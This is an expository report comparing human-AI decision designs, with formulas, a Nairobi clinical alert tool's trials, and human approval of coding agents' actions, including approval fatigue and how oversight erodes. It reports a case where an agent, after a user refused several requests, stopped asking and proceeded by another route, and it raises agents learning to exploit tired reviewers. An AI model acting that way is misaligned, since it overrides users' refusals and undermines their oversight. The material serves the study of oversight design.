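Suppose a person is right with probability *h* and an AI with probability *a*, on questions with two possible answers. Assume that their errors are independent, that all the people are equally accurate, and that nobody abandons an answer the AI agrees with. When the AI disagrees with a person, the person adopts a share *r* of its correct advice and a share *f* of its wrong advice.

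Each design can reach the right answer in three ways. The person and the AI may both be right, or only the person, or only the AI. If both are wrong, they agree on the wrong answer and neither design can correct it. Adding up the three ways gives:

- Accuracy with advice = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *h*)*ar*
- Accuracy of the tree = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The formula for the tree replaces the advised person's willingness to keep or change an answer with the tie-breaker's accuracy, *h*. This example assumes that people are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%, and it uses the average rates from the ten datasets, *r* = 0.34 and *f* = 0.20.

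| | Share of cases | Right with advice | Right with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.68 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| Only the person right | 0.12 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Only the AI right | 0.17 | 0.058 | 0.136 |
| Both wrong | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.834 | 0.912 |

The whole difference between the two setups comes from cases in which only the AI is right. In those cases, a person advised by the AI accepts its answer about a third of the time, whereas a new human tie-breaker picks the right answer four-fifths of the time.

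A majority vote of three people has an accuracy of *h*² + 2*h*²(1 − *h*), or 0.896 here. The tree's formula simplifies to *h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*a*, which is the same expression with the AI's accuracy *a* in place of one *h*. If errors are independent, the tree beats the vote exactly when the AI is more accurate than the people.

The tree also uses less human time. The first person and the AI disagree in 29% of cases, so the tree needs an average of 1.29 human judgments per case. A sequential vote requires two people for every case and a third only when they disagree, for an average of 2.32 judgments.

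These formulas give equal weight to both kinds of error. In the April data, the tree had higher sensitivity than advice in all ten datasets, but higher specificity in only half of them. An organisation can adjust this balance by changing the AI's threshold. If the threshold is so low that the AI calls every case positive, one person's "yes" is enough for a positive result. If it is so high that the AI calls none positive, both people must say yes. Thresholds in between allow trade-offs between the two kinds of error that are not possible with two people alone.

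### Why an advised person can do worse than the AI

In the worked example, AI advice raises a person's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.834. The AI alone would have reached 0.85, so the pair lacks complementarity.

The person overrules the AI in about 21% of cases, correcting a mistake in 9.6% of all cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 11.2%. Because the person is right in only 46% of the cases where they overrule the AI, the AI would be more accurate alone. If the person adopted correct advice 44% of the time instead of 34%, their final answers would be as accurate as the AI's.

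*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general rule for cases where the final answer always follows the human and the AI when they agree. The combination is more accurate than either alone exactly when the human's answer is right more often than wrong where it prevails over the AI's, and the AI's answer is right more often than wrong where it prevails over the human's. High accuracy on either side does not guarantee this.

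They tested the idea on seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis, and then gave a final one. The combination beat both the clinicians and the AI in three studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the accuracy of the clinicians' final diagnoses was between the two. In one of these four, on knee scans, clinicians kept a correct diagnosis 202 times when the AI was wrong, and kept a wrong diagnosis 238 times when the AI was correct. In a study of colonoscopy videos, where clinicians were more accurate than the AI, these figures were 954 and 251.

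Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", suggesting that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts may have a simpler explanation. If the AI is more accurate than the clinician, it will be right in most of their disagreements, so even a confident clinician needs to be selective about overruling it.

### Too little trust, or trust in the wrong cases

People who get advice from an AI can go wrong by giving it too little or too much weight overall, or by trusting it on the wrong cases. Berger and colleagues separate these problems with signal detection theory, a method for describing how well people tell a signal (here, correct advice) from noise (wrong advice).

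The method converts each adoption rate into a position on a normal curve, written *z*. The person's ability to tell correct advice from wrong is *d′* = *z*(*r*) − *z*(*f*), where zero means no ability. The person's general reluctance to take advice is *c* = −½[*z*(*r*) + *z*(*f*)], where a positive number means the person tends to reject it. The average rates of 0.34 and 0.20 give a low *d′* of about 0.43 and a clearly reluctant *c* of about 0.63.

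Suppose the person in the worked example became optimally willing to take advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. They would adopt most opposing advice, right or wrong, and their accuracy would rise from 0.834 to about 0.857. Reluctance therefore explains roughly two percentage points of the gap to the tree's 0.912. To close the rest, the person would need to get better at recognizing when the AI is wrong.

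The balance varied between datasets. On hotel reviews, where the AI was far better than people, people could have matched the tree just by taking more of the AI's advice. On book reviews, where both people and the AI were right more than 80% of the time, matching the tree would have required people to get much better at telling good advice from bad. The model correctly predicted which design would win in 37 of 41 comparisons. It also showed that explanations from the AI did not consistently improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

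### Evidence from other experiments

People who receive AI advice often perform better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are mainly evidence about advice. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, which uses standard deviations to make different tasks comparable.

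Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better in each experiment. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

One experiment in the analysis shows both patterns with the same interface and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with advice |
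|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer. The pooled results are consistent with this hypothesis but do not test it.

Later evidence is mixed on how general the loss is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the same meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found a loss again for generative AI. It draws on 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers did not measure the AI on its own.

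AI agents found and read the papers for this analysis, and the authors checked samples of 30 at each stage. The analysis updates itself as new papers appear, but it includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so the models in it lag behind current ones.

Results were better in studies where people and the AI did different parts of a task, which fits the idea that having both make the same decision wastes some of what each can do. The paper treats this as an idea to test in further experiments, because the studies also differed in other ways.

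### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

The worked example overstates the tree's usual accuracy because it assumes independent errors. If errors were independent, tie-breakers would be right equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. In the April data, they were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong, so people and the AI tended to fail on the same cases. Replacing the tie-breaker's 0.80 in the example with these two rates lowers the tree's accuracy from 0.912 to about 0.857, less than one percentage point above the AI alone.

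In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (February 2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues had already worked out how correlated errors affect the design. They measure the overlap between two judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if the judges agree only as often as chance would produce given their accuracies, and 1 if they always agree. To create a given overlap, they let the AI and the second person each copy the first person's answer with some probability and otherwise judge independently. This produces the same pattern of shared errors as a real tree, even though nobody in a real tree copies anyone.

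For people who are 80% accurate and an AI that is 85% accurate, the formulas in the paper give these results:

| Overlap (kappa) | Tree | Three-person vote | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 0.896 | 0.850 |
| 0.2 between all judges | 0.876 | 0.861 | 0.850 |
| 0.5 between all judges | 0.834 | 0.824 | 0.850 |
| 0.5 between people, 0.2 between the first person and the AI | 0.847 | 0.824 | 0.850 |

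The last row is closest to what researchers usually find, since people tend to agree with one another more than with a machine. Such an AI is more useful than another person because it makes different mistakes from people. Even so, the tree performs slightly worse than the AI alone, because two people who make the same mistake can outvote the AI.

In an extreme case, suppose the AI fails on 15 of 100 cases, and every staff member fails on those 15 and the same five others. The first person and the AI disagree only on those five, and the AI is right each time. The tie-breaker repeats the first person's mistakes, so the tree gets 80 cases right, the same as one person alone. If the people and the AI failed on exactly the same cases, they would never disagree, and a tie-breaker would have nothing to correct.

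Berger and colleagues also tested the tree on recorded choices from six datasets covering skin lesions, deepfakes, rearrests and geopolitical forecasts. It was more accurate than a three-person vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It also beat votes by fifteen people. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset. On these tasks, keeping people involved would need a justification other than average accuracy, such as accountability or protection against unusual failures.

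This problem becomes harder to avoid as AI becomes more capable. Even if errors are independent, a majority vote between an AI and two people who are each 80% accurate beats the AI alone only while the AI's accuracy is below about 94%. Above that, when the two people outvote the AI, they are more likely to be wrong than right.

Overlap also distorts how people use advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who do not. If one of them flags a patient, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, it is 83%.

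Now suppose the AI has only reread the test result on which the doctor already relied. Its agreement adds nothing, and the probability stays at 6.5%, but a doctor who takes the agreement as independent confirmation will believe that it is 83%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. In the mathematical model that Amin and colleagues build around it, the best arrangement depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has:

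- With little overlap, advice helps at first, but a sufficiently good AI eventually does better alone.
- With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse. Advice from a stronger AI helps, until the AI becomes good enough to do better alone.
- With high overlap, advice is never the best choice. Either the person or the AI should decide alone.

In this model, a person who learned to allow for shared evidence would always benefit from advice.

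### The case for advice

The best reason not to give up on AI advice may be that people can learn to use it better. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Participants typically judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on whether their answers were right, so they could hardly learn when to trust the AI. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

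Combinations of humans and AI outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.30 standard deviations when people had both explanations and feedback, but fell short by 0.31 when people had explanations without feedback. The gain is uncertain because only 24 results had both, with an uncertainty range from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so something other than feedback could explain the difference.

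The April datasets provide slight evidence in the same direction. Participants who judged beer reviews learned after each answer whether they had been right, and came closest to matching the tree. Those who judged book reviews got the same feedback but fell 2.2 points short. Feedback is also harder to provide outside an experiment. A bank may wait years to see whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

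Advice can also carry more information than a vote. In the tree, an AI that is 51% sure counts as much as one that is 99% sure, whereas an AI adviser can report how sure it is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested AIs that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. When it did so better, the person and the AI together more often outperformed either one alone, and the gain was larger.

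Finally, advice leaves one person in charge. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) proposes that human authority should increase with the risk of a task, and that the AI should challenge the human's reasoning in complex, high-risk decisions. This is a design proposal, not an experimental result, but it addresses something that accuracy figures don't measure. A loan officer advised by an AI can still act on an applicant's reason for a missed payment and explain the eventual decision. In a tree, the AI and a tie-breaker who has read only the file can outvote the officer who spoke to the applicant.

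The tree keeps humans responsible, since at least one person has independently chosen every final answer. But that person may be the first judge in one case and the tie-breaker in the next, so the organisation has to decide in advance who answers to the applicant. With AI advice, the officer clearly answers to the applicant, but may have done little more than repeat the score. Berger and colleagues also warn that people who always see the AI's answer first may gradually lose the skill to judge without it. This cannot be tested with the recorded choices, because it would require months or years of work under each design.

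## An AI that checks clinicians' decisions in Nairobi

In the hybrid confirmation tree, another person steps in when the first disagrees with the AI. A cheaper design sends the AI's objection back to the person who made the decision. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool like this called AI Consult. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship and often have no senior colleague to ask.

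Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinician, thought a four-month-old with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold. She then got a yellow alert from the tool to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard signs of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed.

The best evidence on whether such alerts help patients in general comes from a randomised trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians with AI Consult wrote records that experts rated more highly, but the trial did not show that their patients did better.

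### From the clinician's entry to a coloured signal

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the sequence:

1. The clinician fills in part of the electronic record, such as the symptoms, a diagnosis or a prescription, and moves on to another field.
2. The software sends the record so far to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of minor and serious problems.
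3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can click or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
5. The clinician changes the entry or leaves it alone. After a change, the check runs again.

In one case, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a vomiting two-year-old whose blood test also showed anaemia. After a red alert about the anaemia, the clinician added it to the diagnosis.

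Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, which they did in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

### A red alert is not a veto

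The grid lists AI Consult under "machines confirm" because the software checks decisions the clinician has already made. But the clinician only has to acknowledge a red alert, not agree with it, so the alert is advice given after the decision, and the clinician can reject it just as a physician can dismiss the diabetes warning. The AI in Aberdeen could not overrule "no recall" decisions either, but the ones it flagged went to senior readers who had not made the original decision.

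Penda could make red alerts a real confirmation step by requiring a second clinician to approve any decision that stays red. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital with a similar rule. Physicians who wanted to override a warning had to get a password from a pharmacist, who explained the danger. They still overrode 65.3% of the warnings.

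A strict rule would also be more disruptive in Nairobi, where Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour. Some red alerts are wrong. Experts in the trial reviewed 1,000 and judged the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. If the software could block treatment, patients with wrong alerts would have to wait while someone overruled it.

### The randomised trial

Between April and July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients. It randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Six Kenyan family physicians judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days, without knowing which group the clinician was in. Failure included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to emergency care, and a missed diagnosis.

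Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups, with one supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw count was slightly higher with the tool.

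The trial was large enough to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, but not a modest benefit. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The same physicians rated 2,000 records. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But there was little change in the particular treatments examined. Clinicians handled antibiotics correctly for 42% of feverish patients with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Treatment of high blood pressure and referrals for malnutrition were also similar with and without it. These groups were small, so the trial could have missed a real improvement, but the tool may have improved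 clinicians' records more than their care of patients.

At about $0.04 per patient, the model was cheap to run. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient.

### The first study and the effect of coaching

An earlier study by Penda and OpenAI had found fewer errors. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits with 106 clinicians, although the two groups in their table add up to 39,579 visits. For clinicians without the tool, the model ran without showing its alerts, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

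A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing that the study involved an AI tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Prescribing an antibiotic for no documented reason, for example, earned a 1 for treatment.

In the first month, clinicians had initial training but no continuing encouragement to use the tool. In March, Penda began coaching them.

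| Type of error | AI group compared with the other group, first month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% fewer | 31.8% fewer |
| Tests | 13.8% fewer | 10.3% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% fewer | 16.0% fewer |
| Treatment | 4.3% fewer | 12.7% fewer |

The first-month differences in diagnosis and treatment could have been due to chance. After coaching began, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Treatment errors were still very common, as the paper's figures imply that they fell from about 57% of visits to 49%.

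The coaching focused on the share of visits in which the model's last response to any part of the record was red. This share started at 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians with the tool were leaving most of the problems it flagged uncorrected. Penda told each clinician how their share compared with their colleagues', and respected clinicians at each clinic gave weekly feedback. The share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group.

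Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also fixed the software during the first month. Responses had been slow, and red alerts had not always appeared. That month, an infant with low oxygen died after the model had recommended oxygen in a red alert, and the researchers could not tell whether the clinician had seen the alert. In the group without the tool, where the model ran without showing its output to clinicians, a young adult with chest pain died after it had produced several red alerts.

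Patients reported similar outcomes in both groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. This difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda got answers from only about 39% of patients.

There are reasons to be cautious about the fall in errors. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with a kappa of only 0.22 for treatment, though random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones. That could explain why the raters found missing patient advice less often in the AI Consult group, but it is a less convincing explanation for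 the fall in inappropriate medication from 59.4% of visits to 52.3%.

### False alerts when errors are rare

Software that warns about dangerous drug combinations is much older than language models, and clinicians dismiss most of its warnings. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied 24,849 such alerts in American primary care and found that clinicians overrode 60% of them. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% appropriate.

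As with the bank's lending model, even fairly accurate software produces mostly false alerts if errors are rare. Suppose the software catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound decisions. The table shows the results for 1,000 decisions.

| Decisions that contain an error | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 68% |
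| 10 | 9 | 99 | 92% |

If a share *p* of decisions contain an error, and the software flags a share *d* of those decisions and a share *w* of sound ones, the share of alerts that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*w*).

In the last row, a clinician who dismisses every alert unread will be right 92% of the time but miss nine errors. Alert fatigue develops this way, as people see so many unhelpful alerts that they stop paying attention to the important ones. Requests to approve an AI agent's actions can have the same effect. For half of the alerts in the last row to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only nine of the 990 sound decisions, or less than 1%.

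AI Consult has an easier task because treatment errors are so common at Penda. Excluding red alerts that clinicians had already resolved, the physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the last response on treatment was red, compared with 54% for yellow and 34% for green. A red response therefore roughly doubles the odds of an error. In a clinic where only 5% of treatments contained an error, doubling the odds would raise the probability to about 10%, so about nine out of ten red alerts would be false.

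Severity tiers reduce interruptions by reserving pop-ups for the most likely or most harmful errors. Penda set the tiers by giving the model examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, trigger a red alert because a clinician needs them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first, but there were so many that Penda relaxed the rule. But the tiers are limited by the model's judgment. For the choice of tests, errors were about equally common whether the last response was red, yellow or green.

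Evidence from older systems is mixed. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe drug interaction alerts at the hospital where the software sorted alerts by severity, but only 34% at the other. The 100% rate may mean that the software did not let clinicians override these alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* cites another study in which clinicians overrode 87.3% of the highest-severity alerts. Labelling an alert as severe does not help much if clinicians have learned that most severe alerts are unimportant.

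### Do clinicians become less careful?

A clinician who expects the software to catch mistakes may accept bad advice, or may gradually lose the ability to work without it.

In the trial, clinicians neglected good advice more often than they followed advice blindly. The experts considered the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of the 1,000 red alerts, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts thought the clinician's choice to follow or ignore the advice was justified in just 28.4% of cases.

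The earlier, click-to-use version is more concerning. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits. Yet in 67 of the 115 visits where the model gave harmful advice, that advice appeared in the final notes. Penda's own audit of 100 cases from the same version had found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of cases contained harmful advice, as in the larger review, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards.

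The 2025 study offers some encouraging evidence about clinicians' skill. Korom and colleagues tracked the share of visits in which the model's *first* response to some part of the record was red, before the clinician had received any feedback on that part. Over 11 weeks, this share fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. If clinicians had become careless, the share should have risen. The fall suggests that they learned to avoid common mistakes, or at least learned what to write to avoid a red alert.

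But these clinicians still had the tool, so the result does not show how they would perform without it. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on AI could erode skills, citing an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of this risk among doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies.

A direct test would follow clinicians after they lost the tool. The trial began at Penda four days after the first study ended and randomised clinicians again, so some of its control group had probably just spent 11 weeks with AI Consult, but the trial did not analyse them separately. Penda could run the test by hiding the alerts for a few weeks while the model kept recording what it would have flagged. It may be reluctant to do this for long, since Korom told TIME that "we probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this".

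## One user approving the actions of an AI agent

An AI agent does the work and a person approves its steps, whereas in Nairobi the software checks what a clinician has done. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files and run commands on the user's computer. Computer-use agents operate websites and programs through the screen, by clicking and typing. Both kinds can take hundreds of actions on one task, a few of which may delete files or spend money.

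### What triggers a request, and what a "yes" allows

When its users approve actions manually, Claude Code reads and searches files freely but asks before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In Codex's default mode, the need for approval depends more on where an action takes place. The agent can edit files in a chosen folder and run commands inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, but must ask before doing anything outside it, such as contacting a website. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that 720 of 10,000 actions in a snapshot of use at OpenAI would have required approval in this mode.

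Computer-use agents usually ask for approval before certain kinds of action. OpenAI's Operator, for example, asked before placing an order. But participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) were frustrated that it chose between several valid options without consulting them.

Approval requests often give the user little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent do whatever that script contains. Of the 290 reports of file damage in that study, 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative (a few had both problems). Harm can also build up over several steps that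 each look harmless, so *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes requests that link an action to the agent's earlier ones and show their combined effect.

A user's approval may cover one action, the rest of the session or every similar action from then on. Someone tired of approving Python scripts can allow all commands that start with "python", which permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written some kind of standing rule for such commands, and that many of the rules were this broad.

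A user's refusal may rule out less than the user intends. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users need separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach.

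### An approver who wants the task finished

In the grid, this arrangement counts as an individual expert who confirms, but many users are not experts in what they approve. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of individual Codex users who are not developers has grown 137-fold since August 2025, faster than the number of developers. At OpenAI, staff in non-technical jobs regularly use Codex for coding and debugging.

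The approver also has a stake in the decision. A loan officer who approves a loan does not receive the money, but an agent's user is waiting for the result, and every refusal delays it. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Another described having three hours to deliver some code and deciding to test and ship it without reading it.

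### How often people approve, and what they miss

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier in the year, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting a task. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate proves little by itself, as with SCHUFA's scores. Plans also give people more to disagree about, including matters of taste.

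To test whether people refuse dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them work on coding tasks. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

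This is approval fatigue, which resembles alert fatigue among clinicians. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. People who click quickly may also have reached more requests, which would make the effect of tiredness look larger than it is. And Anthropic published the results to support a change that reduces manual approval.

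People describe themselves as more careful than this. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found much better results under easier conditions. People from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and took about eight seconds per request.

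Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions, and 18 requests are too few to tire most people. They also saw an unwanted action every two or three requests, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. Real work is closer to Anthropic's test, so Yan's figure is probably too optimistic for it, even though a dangerous command should be easier to refuse than a lounge pass.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

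Tiredness within a session is only part of a broader argument by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer", and it runs as follows:

1. Nobody can test in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so someone has to judge its actions while it works.
2. Judging them takes attention, knowledge of the task and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing.
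3. Agents produce more than a person can follow, so users turn to shortcuts and routine approval.
4. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep the user's skills in practice. The user is then least able to step in when something unusual happens, a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983.
5. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to produce whatever tired people approve most readily.

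The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

| Claim | Evidence from agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests reduce attention | Anthropic's planted commands; users' own reports | Browser warnings and hospital alerts |
| Users rely on shortcuts | Developers assume that an agent will follow its plan, and that code is correct if it passes its tests | Chatbot users mistake fluent writing or citations for accuracy |
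| Users lose track of the work | Developers feel distant from code they must review; students understand their code less well | Operators of older automated systems |
| Skills decline over months or years | Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that follows agent users over time | Other professions that use AI; people who write essays with chatbots |
| Training on approvals makes agents exploit tired reviewers | None yet | Users prefer chatbots that agree with them too readily |

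Much of the evidence on developers comes from interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which can show that a habit exists but not how much harm it causes. The finding on students comes from a study by Balepur and colleagues, which Salerno and colleagues summarize.

The slogan also combines two different processes. Approving requests tires people, but their skills decline because the agent does the work. Someone who ran an agent without overseeing it would get just as little practice. Breaks and fewer requests could help with tiredness, while keeping up skills would require doing some of the work without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both kinds of measure but have not tested them on people who supervise agents.

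They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not rule adaptation out, and users are already changing how they supervise agents.

### From approving to monitoring

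Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users of Claude Code with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

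Anthropic interprets this as experienced users moving from approving each step to watching for problems, which in Baum and Laux's terms changes the user from a gate to a switch.

That may be true, but interruptions would rise even if people watched no more closely than before, because users who have turned off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. The reasons for interrupting are also mostly about getting the task done. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Neither figure measures how many harmful actions users caught. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with agents from the start.

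In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works and 52.3% said they check the result afterwards, but 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring.

Monitoring also gets harder when several agents run at once. At Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, 86.6% of the most engaged users had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top tenth. On Anthropic's service for software developers, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, which have more steps to follow. Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

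*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity that someone has been given responsibility for, and adds that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognize a problem and the power to act on it. By this standard, a user who turns off approvals but follows the agent's work still oversees it, in a different way, while one who turns them off and switches to something else has mostly given up oversight. Usage data cannot easily distinguish these two users.

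Monitoring works best for mistakes that develop slowly or that the user can undo. Even a careful observer cannot stop a deletion that takes less than a second, so irreversible actions still need approval beforehand. Such actions may be rare. Anthropic estimates that they make up 0.8% of the actions on its developer service.

### An attention budget

Suppose an agent makes 300 approval requests a day and the user spends 10 seconds on each, or 50 minutes in total. If the user saw only the riskiest tenth, those 30 requests would take five minutes at the same pace. The user could also spend 100 seconds on each and still finish in 50 minutes.

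The share of harmful actions that the user catches is *s* × *c*, where *s* is the share of harmful actions that the selection shows the user and *c* is the share of those shown that the user refuses. We can roughly estimate *c* from the rates in Anthropic's experiment by treating the day as one session. The user would then refuse 17% of harmful actions among the first 50 requests and 5% after that, which averages 7% over 300 requests. With only 30 requests, *c* would be 17%.

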